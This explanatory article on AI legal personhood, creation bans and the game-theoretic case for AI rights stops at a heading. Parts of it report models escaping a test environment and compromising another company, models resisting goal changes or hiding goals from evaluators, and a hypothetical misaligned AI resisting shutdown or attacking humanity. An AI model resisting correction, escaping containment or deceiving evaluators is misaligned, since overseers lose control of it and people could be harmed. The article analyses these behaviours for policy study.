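# Granting AI systems rights and citizenship, or restricting their creation: two principles for governing advanced AI

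## What an AI system is in law, and who may build one

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can settle the legal status of existing systems or control the making of new ones. Laws on legal status determine whether a system is property or can hold rights and duties, and perhaps become a citizen. A creation ban forbids building AI systems of a defined kind, either permanently or until certain conditions hold. A consent requirement allows developers to build them only after a named party, such as the public, a regulator or other states, has agreed.

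A country could adopt either proposal without the other, though people often discuss them together because both respond to the prospect of machines that equal or surpass human beings. Giving some AI systems rights would not restrict developers from building more, and banning new systems would leave existing ones the property of the companies that run them. British law on dangerous dogs similarly makes breeding pit bull terriers an offence and has separate provisions for those already alive.

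### Subjects and objects

Most legal systems distinguish between subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Subjects are called legal persons, and objects are things that legal persons can own or use. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) traces this division to Roman law and the early common law. It also cites a New York judge who wrote, in a 2015 case about chimpanzees, that the law has no position in between.

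The division between subjects and objects matters most when someone is harmed. An object cannot owe anyone compensation, so a court looks for the subject responsible for it. If a car's brakes fail, the injured person sues the manufacturer. If a dog bites someone, the owner pays, in many places even if the owner wasn't careless. Where no subject is responsible, lawyers speak of an "act of God", and whoever suffered the loss bears it. Sometimes a case is named after an object, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), but the casks had no rights, and naming them was a way to decide who got the wine when the owner was absent or unknown.

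The law can protect something it classes as an object. Alexander and colleagues point out that jurisdictions with laws against animal cruelty class animals as objects. Philosophers say that a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. Most people would grant moral status to a dog, which is not a legal person, but few would grant it to a limited company, which is one.

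### Persons, rights and citizens

There are two kinds of legal person. A natural person is one whose status the law recognises because of what it is, and today only human beings qualify. A juridical person, such as a company, is one that the law creates for a purpose and can dissolve. Alexander and colleagues call them "non-fictional" and "fictional" persons, using "fictional" in its older sense of "made" rather than "unreal".

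A company is the most familiar example of a juridical person. If two people register their bakery as a company, the company itself can own the ovens, sign the lease, borrow from the bank, sue and be sued. It can also commit a crime. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, gives roughly this list as what corporate personhood usually includes. He adds that an entity either is a legal person or isn't, but that the rights and duties of legal persons vary. American companies, for instance, have many constitutional protections but not the right against self-incrimination, and Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no duties. Lawmakers gave companies their rights and duties because they found the arrangement useful. A court can look past a company to the people behind it if they have abused the corporate form (lawyers call this "piercing the corporate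 veil"), and in some circumstances it can wind the company up.

Chesterman counts a river in New Zealand and temples in India as truly non-human legal persons. Alexander and colleagues reply, in effect, that the person in such a case is an organisation of human guardians with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself, and so is more like a company than it first appears. On their account, an AI system could not literally be a juridical person either, though the law could create one to go with it.

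Personhood differs from rights, which are the particular claims that a legal person holds. A newborn baby, for example, is fully a person. She has a right to life and can inherit a house, but she cannot vote or sell the house herself, and her parents act for her. Her basic rights do not depend on her abilities or her usefulness to anyone. Registering her birth gives her a legal identity, meaning official recognition that this particular natural person exists before the law, but she is already a person without it. An unregistered child has the same basic rights but may struggle to use them, which is one reason the United Nations has made legal identity for all a development goal.

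Citizenship is membership of a state, and it adds political rights such as voting to the rights that every natural person has. A Canadian nurse who lives and works in Japan is a natural person there, so she can own a flat, take her landlord to court and expect a fair trial. But she cannot vote in Japanese elections, and the government can decline to renew her permission to stay. International lawyers call this membership "nationality". A state that strips someone of it must not leave that person stateless, and Alexander and colleagues regard the removal of a legal identity as an even more drastic violation.

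The phrase "rights for AI" can therefore mean two things. Lawmakers might create a juridical person connected with an AI system, based on what suits human beings. Or they might recognise the system itself as a natural person, which Alexander and colleagues argue should depend on what the system deserves. They think a manufactured system can be a natural person because "natural" in this context is the opposite of "conventional", not of "manufactured".

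### Models, weights and instances

It is less obvious what "the system itself" would be. Developers make a modern AI system in a training run, a long computation in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well on its training material. The weights define the trained system, which is called a model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run it. Each running copy is an instance. A popular model may have many thousands of instances running at once, all with the same weights and each handling a different conversation or task.

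A lawmaker who wanted to give a model rights would have to specify exactly what would hold them. A company has one entry in the company register and a person has one birth certificate, but it is not obvious what counts as one AI system. This is why Alexander and colleagues limit their proposal to systems that are "suitably individuated" as well as advanced.

For rules about building AI systems, the size of the training run matters more. It is usually measured by the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, used in training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). Above it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties. The total doesn't measure a model's ability, and a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations.

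Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, defines it similarly, as surpassing human cognition in every domain. Legislators have used the word more loosely.

### The legal status of AI systems in late 2026

Courts and legislatures have treated AI systems as objects wherever they have ruled on the matter. Alexander and colleagues found this in 2025 after surveying the law on accidents, copyright and AI safety, and the 2026 decisions are consistent with it.

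The clearest rulings are American. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The government had argued that the statute makes sense only for human authors, because it measures the term of copyright by the author's life plus 70 years and a machine has no lifespan in law. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Thaler V. Perlmutter* cautions that declining to hear a case leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not endorse it. Thaler also lost a parallel patent case over inventions in 2022, and according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Denies Cert In AI Authorship Case*, the US patent office confirmed in November 2025 that an AI system cannot be an inventor.

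Accident and injury cases are messier but have the same legal basis. When a self-driving system crashes, courts divide the blame among the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain. Chatbot cases are more awkward. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over harm that a chatbot's words allegedly caused, the company argued that users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech, not that the chatbot had a right to speak. The court answered that the company had not explained why a language model's output was speech. Alexander and colleagues see real strain in cases like this, but conclude that treating today's systems as persons would cause more problems than it solved.

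Two well-known events from 2017 look like exceptions. Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Chesterman calls this a gimmick and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a face. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the request created no such status.

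Argentina has come closest to something new with President Javier Milei's June 2026 proposal for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents could own and operate without human shareholders (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). The bill was still before the Senate when iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* described it, and the leader of the governing party's senators had by then announced changes to require responsible humans. Even in the original version, the company, not the software running it, would have been the legal person with rights, duties and assets.

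Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, that none has to, and that for now none should. Some American legislators want exclusion laws, which forbid treating AI systems as legal persons. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho and Utah among the states that have passed or considered such laws.

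### Who may build one

As of early December 2026, no country is known to have a law in force that forbids building advanced AI. Developers must obey the safety, privacy and product rules that apply where they work, but they do not need anyone's permission to try to build superintelligence.

One city, Bloomington, Indiana, has banned AI that would vastly outperform any human and improve itself autonomously. Its council passed the ordinance in early November 2026. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, said in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) that it is not currently enforceable, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when AI will reach it. He hopes that hundreds of cities will copy the ordinance and push higher levels of government to address the subject. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana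 University, called the ordinance pointless and compared it to a ban on drugs that are "too strong".

Two national legislatures are considering bills from September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills to fears of powerful systems escaping human control. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems.

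Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The British bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill and that the government considered it the wrong approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much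 further than its second reading, which was due on 13 November.

The three texts forbid different things, so a system might meet one definition and not the others. According to Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than beating humans at everything. The British definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), depends on whether a system could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the authorities.

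### Treaties, custom and declarations

A statute in one country does not bind a laboratory in another, and the sponsors of both national bills want their governments to seek international agreement as well. International rules differ in whom they bind and how firmly.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not bind them. North Korea did join, but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Treaties mostly place duties on states, which then need their own laws to control companies and individuals. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, published a draft Agreement against superintelligence, which would become a treaty if states adopted it.

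Customary international law forms without a treaty, when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires them to. The immunity of ambassadors, for example, was customary law long before states wrote it into a treaty in 1961. A customary rule binds every state except one that objected persistently while the rule was forming, and a few rules, such as the prohibition of slavery, bind even persistent objectors. Neither AI personhood nor a creation ban is customary law, since there is no general state practice of either.

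A declaration states what governments think or intend. It creates no legal duty, though a state that ignores it may face political consequences. Some declarations have later led to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when the United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1948. States put most of its content into two treaties in 1966, and many lawyers now regard parts of it as customary international law.

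## Two ways the law could make an AI system a person

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person in two ways. It could incorporate, which means creating a juridical person and connecting it with the system, or it could recognise the system itself as a natural person.

Alexander and colleagues, who are a human rights lawyer, a philosopher and a civil lawyer, compared both routes with current law, which treats every AI system as an object. They judged all three options by coherence, meaning that the rules of a legal system should make sense together, without contradictions or arbitrary exceptions. This standard let them set aside whether AI systems can feel anything. Someone who is sure that machines will never be conscious may still want consistent law on marriage and inheritance.

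### The argument from coherence

Their warnings come from history. Roman slaves were property, and under early Roman law nobody could sue them, yet many ran businesses and bought goods for their owners. In Canada, most women could vote in federal elections from 1918 but could not sit in the Senate until a court ruled in 1929 that they were "persons" under the constitution. In both cases the law treated someone as a person for one purpose but not another, and it became harder to apply.

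Alexander and colleagues expect similar trouble if people come to treat humanoid robots as companions. Suppose a country let a man marry his robot but still classed the robot as an object. The robot could not consent to the wedding or pay tax, and if the couple adopted a daughter, it would have no authority to sign her up for swimming lessons. A neighbouring country might refuse to recognise the marriage. Today's disputes over accidents and copyright are milder because courts can settle them by deciding which human or company is responsible.

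The argument depends on a forecast of what people will want, and lawmakers could also keep the law consistent by refusing it, for example by banning marriage to robots. Alexander and colleagues doubt that such a ban would last if many voters wanted these marriages and the robots seemed to understand what marriage involves. Inheritance is easier to handle, because American states already let owners leave money in trust for a pet's care while the pet remains an object. But a trustee decides how to spend that money, so a trust would not satisfy someone who wanted the robot to decide.

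### Incorporation, and the example of a river

Incorporation would start with a new statute, or with an application to a company registry under an existing one. The founders would define which AI system the juridical person covered and give it rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and being liable for damage. They would name people to act for it, because a juridical person cannot sign a lease or instruct a lawyer by itself. They would also have to decide who could dissolve it and who would then receive its property.

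A city council could do this for the AI system that drives the city's buses by creating a body with a three-member board, a bank account and a duty to compensate injured passengers. If the arrangement worked badly, the council could change those duties or dissolve the body, and it could keep or scrap the software.

One advantage of this route is that nobody has to decide what an AI system is. A model may run on servers in several countries, and it is unclear whether an updated model is the same individual or a new one. The founders could specify that the body is responsible for the current version and all later ones. They could also choose its rights, within the limits that apply to companies. Those limits are wide in the United States, where the Supreme Court has recognised free speech rights for companies and religious freedom for some private ones. The body could also hold money on the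 system's behalf, which some researchers think would give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people.

New Zealand's Whanganui River shows how a body of this kind can work. The Māori tribes of the river regard it as a living being that nobody can own, so simply giving them title to it would not have suited them. In 2017 Parliament made the river a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. The Crown and the tribes each nominate one human representative to act in the river's name. If a factory polluted the water, these two would decide whether to sue, and they would hire the lawyers and manage any damages. They also administer a fund for the river's health, to which the government contributed NZ$30 million. Colombia's Atrato River and Quebec's Magpie River have human guardians too.

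Under the statute, the river is the legal person, while Alexander and colleagues argue that the organisation of guardians is. In either case, humans carry out all of the river's legal acts. This works because the river makes no requests of its own, and nobody seeks to marry it or appoint it to run a business.

An AI system might well make requests, and a statute could require its guardians to follow them. Alexander and colleagues argue that an object cannot speak in law, so a duty to "listen" to one makes little sense. This may be less of a problem than they suggest, since index fund managers already have to follow the output of a formula. Their other objection is harder to answer. The Whanganui tribes have lived with their river for centuries and can say what is good for it, but no one knows a new AI system that well.

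### Three objections to incorporation

Alexander and colleagues reject incorporation for future robots and agents that people treat as partners or colleagues. Their main objection is that the new legal person would be the company, not the AI system. Two bakers who own a company can direct it because they are already persons. An AI system would remain an object, probably the developer's property, and would have no right to control the company that bore its name. Alexander and colleagues draw a comparison with abolition, where the remedy was to free the slaves, not to set up companies with controlling interests in them.

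They also object that courts and lawmakers can withdraw a juridical person's rights. An AI system whose freedom depended on an entry in a company register could lose it when policy changed. Human rights are harder to remove. Under the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, for example, states may suspend some rights in an emergency but never the ban on slavery. Alexander and colleagues concede, though, that states might need to limit even a recognised AI system's basic rights to protect humanity, most likely through a widely signed treaty.

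A juridical person would also have the wrong rights. A company can own a house, but it cannot marry, and courts do not give it a right to personal liberty. Incorporating an AI system would therefore do nothing about marriage or slavery, the main reasons for considering personhood. Letting companies vote would give an extra vote to whoever controlled one. A legislature also could not incorporate an AI system as a trial and later "upgrade" the company into a natural person, because the company and the AI system would be different things.

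All of this assumes that the aim is to benefit the AI system. If a legislature only wants a defendant that can pay, it doesn't matter that the defendant isn't the software. Alexander and colleagues largely accept this.

### Recognition and the "existence certificate"

Recognition would work more like registering a birth. A legislature would set out which features make an AI system a natural person. A court or civil registry would then examine a particular system and, if it qualified, enter it in a register. Because an AI system isn't born, Alexander and colleagues suggest an "existence certificate" like a passport or a certificate of nationality. They think the paperwork would be the easy part, since 175 of the 198 states in a World Bank dataset have a national identity system.

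Basic rights would follow automatically. A certified robot could go to court in its own name, and it would have rights to due process, freedom of conscience and some form of continued existence. It would also be free from slavery, so the company that built it could no longer own or sell it. Unlike with companies, the government could not choose which of these rights to grant. The certificate would only be proof, so a robot that met the criteria but had no certificate would still be a person, as an unregistered child is.

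No world court could order reluctant states to take part. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so each country would probably set its own policy. Alexander and colleagues want the United Nations to coordinate the process.

The wording of existing law is another obstacle, because treaties refer to "human" rights. Alexander and colleagues reply that courts have read "man" in legal texts to include women and could likewise read "human" to include AI systems, as they might for intelligent extraterrestrials who asked to live on Earth. The comparison is imperfect because women were always human beings, and a judge could reasonably leave such a large step to legislators.

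### Deciding which systems qualify

The hardest part would be the criteria for personhood. Drawing on the philosopher David Gunkel, Alexander and colleagues describe several problems. Lawmakers would have to decide which feature matters, perhaps sentience (the capacity to feel), agency or rationality. They would also have to define it, although philosophers disagree about what sentience is. Officials would then need a way to detect it in a particular system. A chatbot's output about its own feelings is poor evidence, because developers train chatbots on human writing that is full of descriptions of feelings.

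Even if they solved all this, they would still have to work out which rights suit an AI system. A person dies when their body shuts down, but an AI system might be switched off for a month and resume unharmed, so a right to life could not mean quite the same thing for both.

Alexander and colleagues answer that lawmakers have managed with imperfect definitions before. The drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed about whether a refugee had to fear persecution, and their definition leaves out people who flee a war without being personally targeted. African states filled that gap for Africa with a treaty in 1969. Alexander and colleagues also report near-agreement among philosophers that a being is a person if it can feel and can act on moral reasons. As for detection, engineers can inspect an AI system's design for features that are important in leading theories of consciousness.

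The refugee comparison is more useful for defining which AI systems would count as persons than for identifying them. An official who interviews an asylum seeker may doubt his story but does not doubt that he can suffer. An official assessing an AI system would have to decide whether it can suffer, and even if several theories of consciousness agreed about the system, they could all be wrong.

Counting AI systems would also be difficult. A robot with one body and its own memories might be easy to register, but a registrar would not know whether to issue one certificate for a chatbot model or one for each running instance.

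Partly for this reason, Alexander and colleagues would have the law keep treating current systems, including large language models, as objects. Personhood would not make it clearer who should pay for accidents. And if AI systems could own copyrights, one company might create hundreds of "persons" that each quickly accumulated them.

They tentatively prefer recognition to both alternatives for some future systems with abilities sufficiently like a human being's. They do not say which systems would qualify, and they leave the tests to legislatures and courts, advised by expert panels. They do not recommend building such systems, and they agree with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that the surest way to avoid the problem is not to build robots that raise it. But they think commercial and military momentum is already too strong to reverse.

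### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

The best-known official proposal fell somewhere between incorporation and recognition. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, asked the European Commission to study ways of compensating people injured by robots. Members of Parliament worried that if a robot made its own decisions, the ordinary rules might not identify anyone who had to pay.

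Most of the options on their list were conventional. The law could require producers or owners to buy insurance, as it does for car owners. A compensation fund could cover uninsured damage, its contributors could have limited liability, and a public register could link each robot to its fund. The last option, for the long run, was to make the most sophisticated robots electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members stated in the same resolution that, for now, a human and not a robot must be responsible. Their definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical component, so a chatbot would not have qualified.

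Mady Delvaux, who led the work in Parliament, said she wanted to open a debate about liability and was not presenting personhood as the best solution, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019). Critics still concentrated on the word "person". Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reported 156 signatories that spring. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was among them, Gizmodo reported, and the total later reached 285.

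The signatories thought that Parliament had overrated what robots could do, and they called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). They rejected both available models. If a robot were a natural person, it would have human rights such as dignity and citizenship, which they believed would conflict with European human rights law. If it were more like a company, it would need humans to represent and direct it, and in their view a robot has none.

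Parliament had not proposed human rights for robots, so the complaint about dignity and citizenship did not apply to its proposal. The argument about companies is stronger. Lawmakers could answer it with a statute appointing human directors for the robot, much as New Zealand did for the river. But if people are available to direct the robot, lawmakers could simply make them or their employer liable.

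Alexander and colleagues find the proposal confused for a related reason. Parliament wanted to choose the robot's duties, as lawmakers do for a company, but place them on the machine itself, as if it were a natural person. They argue that these two approaches can't be combined, because an entity either has other people act for it or is a person in its own right.

The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 Parliament took the opposite position and asked for liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims sue companies, partly by letting courts presume a causal link that the victim could not prove. It withdrew the proposal in early 2025.

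*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) cites four reasons the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini gives for the failure of electronic personhood. Its scope was too broad, it lacked safeguards against people using it to escape liability, industry opposed it, and nobody had worked out the details.

### A person that cannot pay

The worry about escaping liability predates the open letter. In 2017 Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that companies could use artificial persons as liability shields. Brensing credits them with the most forceful version of this objection. Chesterman shares the worry, and writes that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for its own crashes, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing.

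Suppose that a delivery company registers the AI system that drives its vans as a juridical person called Courier. The company keeps the vans and all the customers' payments, and Courier owns nothing. A van hits a cyclist, and a court awards her €400,000. Under present law she would normally collect it from the delivery company, the manufacturer or their insurers. If a new statute makes Courier alone liable, she receives nothing. The court cannot send Courier to prison, and if it dissolves Courier, the company can register a replacement the next day. She could ask the court to hold the company responsible for Courier's debt, but courts rarely do this unless someone has abused the corporate form. The company also has less reason to make its vans safe.

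Something similar has happened without AI. In 1985 the International Tin Council, which governments used to support the price of tin, ran out of money. It was a legal person separate from its members, and the House of Lords decided in 1989 that its creditors could not make the member governments pay. In 2017 an Indian court made two rivers, the Ganges and the Yamuna, legal persons. The state government asked who would be liable if the rivers flooded and people sued, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

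The obvious remedy is for the registry to refuse to register Courier until it has €1 million in capital or insurance cover. The cyclist would then receive her €400,000. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh say in a 2025 paper, which Brensing quotes, that an AI agent with legal personhood would need assets in its own name that a court could seize. Similarly, under Roman law an owner could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and people who dealt with the slave could claim against the owner up to the value of that fund. Chesterman notes that some writers on AI have taken up the idea, despite its origins in slavery.

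Capital solves the problem only up to the amount required. If a van hit a crowded bus and the damages came to €5 million, the victims would have to share Courier's €1 million, whereas today they could also pursue the delivery company's own assets. The delivery company would also usually have to supply the capital or pay the premiums. A legislature could achieve the same thing without creating a new person by making the company insure its vans, which was the first option on Parliament's list in 2017.

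Chesterman prefers this kind of solution. He recommends strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. He would also accept corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and subject to the usual rules for companies. Alexander and colleagues likewise think that creating a new legal person would do little for victims, since AI companies can already set up subsidiaries.

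A separate legal person with its own money would be more useful where no owner is left to sue. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose 2025 paper Brensing discusses, call a system "orphan AI" if the person responsible for it has disappeared. A fund the owner had set aside at the start would still be available to victims, but it would protect nobody if the owner had never registered the system.

### Running an AI system through an ordinary company

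Company law may already allow something close to incorporation. In 2016 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that the rules for limited liability companies do not explicitly require a human to be in charge. He argued that a founder could set up a company, bind it by agreement to do whatever a software program decides, and then leave. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied in 2017 that such companies would help people commit crimes and evade responsibility, and that legislatures should prevent them. European rules that require companies to disclose their human owners now partly prevent this, but Brensing knows of no country with a law aimed specifically at companies that software sets up.

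Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, is attempting a more cautious version in Cyprus. His plan uses two companies. An AI system would run the operating company day to day, and this company could make contracts, hold assets and sell services. A holding company, controlled by a human, would own the operating company and serve as its director, and could veto its decisions or shut it down.

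The operating company would keep half of the net profits. The other half would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, including advocacy for recognizing artificial entities. The plan also provides for quarterly public reports, yearly outside audits and immediate suspension if the company breaks criminal law. Brensing's 2026 paper describes the pilot as still under development and contains no results.

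The arrangement is fairly ordinary in law. The operating company is the legal person, and the AI system is software it uses. Brensing accepts this and calls the arrangement "proxy agency". The original version of Argentina's bill went further by doing without human shareholders.

Whether an injured customer would be better off depends on whether the companies could pay. Brensing assigns ultimate liability to the holding company, but it can have as few assets as the company it owns, and limited liability would normally protect the human being who controls it. He answers that courts can look past companies that people set up to avoid their obligations. The plan requires neither minimum capital nor insurance, so if both companies had no assets, the customer would have to persuade a court to look past them.

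## Arguments for AI rights, and the laws that rule them out

Alexander and colleagues defend AI personhood mainly as a way to keep the law coherent. Other writers want rights for AI systems because they expect those rights to protect humans, or because some systems may deserve them. Four American states have passed exclusion laws, which rule out AI personhood on any grounds.

### A game between humans and an advanced AI

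In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving advanced AI systems a few basic rights would make a catastrophic conflict with humans less likely. They mean systems roughly as capable as humans, which can plan ahead, predict what others will do and pursue goals that partly conflict with human ones. Researchers call a system with such goals "misaligned", whether or not it is conscious or hates anyone.

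Under present law, a system like this would belong to the company that built it. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company would have good reason to switch it off or retrain it. Either step would stop the system from reaching its goals, so it would have reason to resist. Because the police and the courts would back the company, the system would also have reason to treat people in general as a threat.

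Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and the AI, in which each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The illustrative numbers below show how much each side gets.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
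|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

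The result assumes that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys part of what both sides want, and that it is better to attack than to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes one in which the outcome depends on whether the AI expects to gain more from confronting humans than from avoiding confrontation. If it expects to gain less, it cooperates with humans who trust it, and peace is possible without new rights. Otherwise, conflict is the only stable outcome.

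Salib and Goldstein think a capable, misaligned system would gain from confrontation under present law. They cite tests in which existing models resisted changes to their goals or hid their goals from evaluators. Those tests make resistance plausible, but they can't show how much a future system would gain from resisting.

### Why a right not to be deleted is not enough

Criminal penalties would not deter the AI in this game, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can. A more promising idea is to forbid owners from deleting or retraining an AI system without good reason, while letting them decide what work it does.

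With one set of payoffs, this succeeds because neither side gains by changing course. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying its owner, compared with 1,000 by fighting. Humans get 3,500 from its work, compared with 3,000 if they left it alone.

But the peace is fragile. Suppose attacks do more damage, so that a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans and the AI then have only 3,999 to share if the AI submits. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer using the AI to ignoring it, so no division gives both enough.

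The AI would also have little reason to trust the promise. Everything it gained from the right would be a loss to its owner, so it could expect humans to withdraw the right once the losses grew large. If humans thought the AI was growing stronger, they would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

### How trade is meant to change the result

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongful harm, all of which companies already have. An AI system could agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Under current law, the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, or the system's owner could take it. With these rights, the system could enforce the agreement, keep what it earned and sue anyone who deliberately damaged it.

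Courts make this kind of exchange possible between human strangers. In the paper's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest sale and 1 if neither keeps their side of the deal. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so each has a reason to cheat and no sale happens. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and costs, the payoff from cheating falls to 2, and honest trade becomes the better choice.

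Humans and an AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. They could instead make many small contracts to trade. If each round of trade is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game, then after 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could have won by attacking.

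This sum treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If both sides value each round 0.06% less than the one before, endless trade is worth exactly 5,000. At any higher rate, an immediate attack is worth more. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that such discounting would generally just require more rounds, but above this limit no number of rounds is enough. The limit is fairly generous if the two sides trade daily, at about 20% a year, but very strict if they trade once a year, when it is only 0.06%.

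They acknowledge that the game must have no known last round. If both sides knew when trade would end, each would plan to attack just before then. Each would expect this and plan to attack a little earlier, and by repeating this reasoning, both would conclude that they should attack at the start.

Even with trade, both sides attacking remains a stable outcome, because a player who expects an attack does better by attacking. If long-term trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI does better by trading only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If trade is worth 5,001, it must think the chance is below about 0.1%. Trust therefore matters a great deal, and Salib and Goldstein think that passing a law on AI rights would help create trust by showing that humans intend to trade.

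Proponents support the argument with research on human conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are weaker evidence about an AI system that can copy itself, because they concern people, who share many needs and cannot copy themselves.

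### Whether an AI would respond to incentives

A fine influences a company because the people who run it fear losing money, their jobs or their freedom, but an AI system might have no such fears. Alexander and Caviola (2026) reply that an AI agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, so a court could punish it by cutting off its access to computers. They add that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour.

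*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also describes cooperation between humans and AI as a repeated game, and finds that current AI development lacks the conditions for it. Even developers cannot read a system's goals, the system has no reason to believe that humans care about its welfare, and it has no recourse against humans who break an agreement. A right to sue would help with broken agreements, but it would not reveal the system's goals, and people who don't know what a system values can't be sure which penalty would deter it. Salib and Goldstein expect prices to reveal some of what it values, since what an AI offers to pay shows what it wants. However, a system planning an attack could make misleading offers.

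They also treat all AI systems as a single player and leave open how to count them. If a thousand instances share one bank account and the same goals, a fine may affect them all. If one instance breaks a contract and the others have different goals, a court would need to know whose money to take.

### When one side could win outright

The proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power. Humans can control weaker systems without offering them anything, and a far stronger system could defeat humanity at almost no risk to itself. Salib and Goldstein write that "[w]e are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are that strong.

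They think the middle range is wide, because even a likely winner may prefer to avoid a war. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40%. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave each of them slightly more than 40%. Humans could keep war unattractive by preparing to disable the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Disabling it might seriously harm the AI and cause people much less trouble.

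The AI must also want something that humans can provide. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can be worthwhile to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she hires an accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computing power might hire people to maintain its servers even if it could direct robots to do the work better.

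People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can employ them without giving up chips. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that wages will cover the cost of food. The argument therefore depends partly on which resource runs short, and it becomes less secure as AI systems improve.

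### Whether wealth would become control

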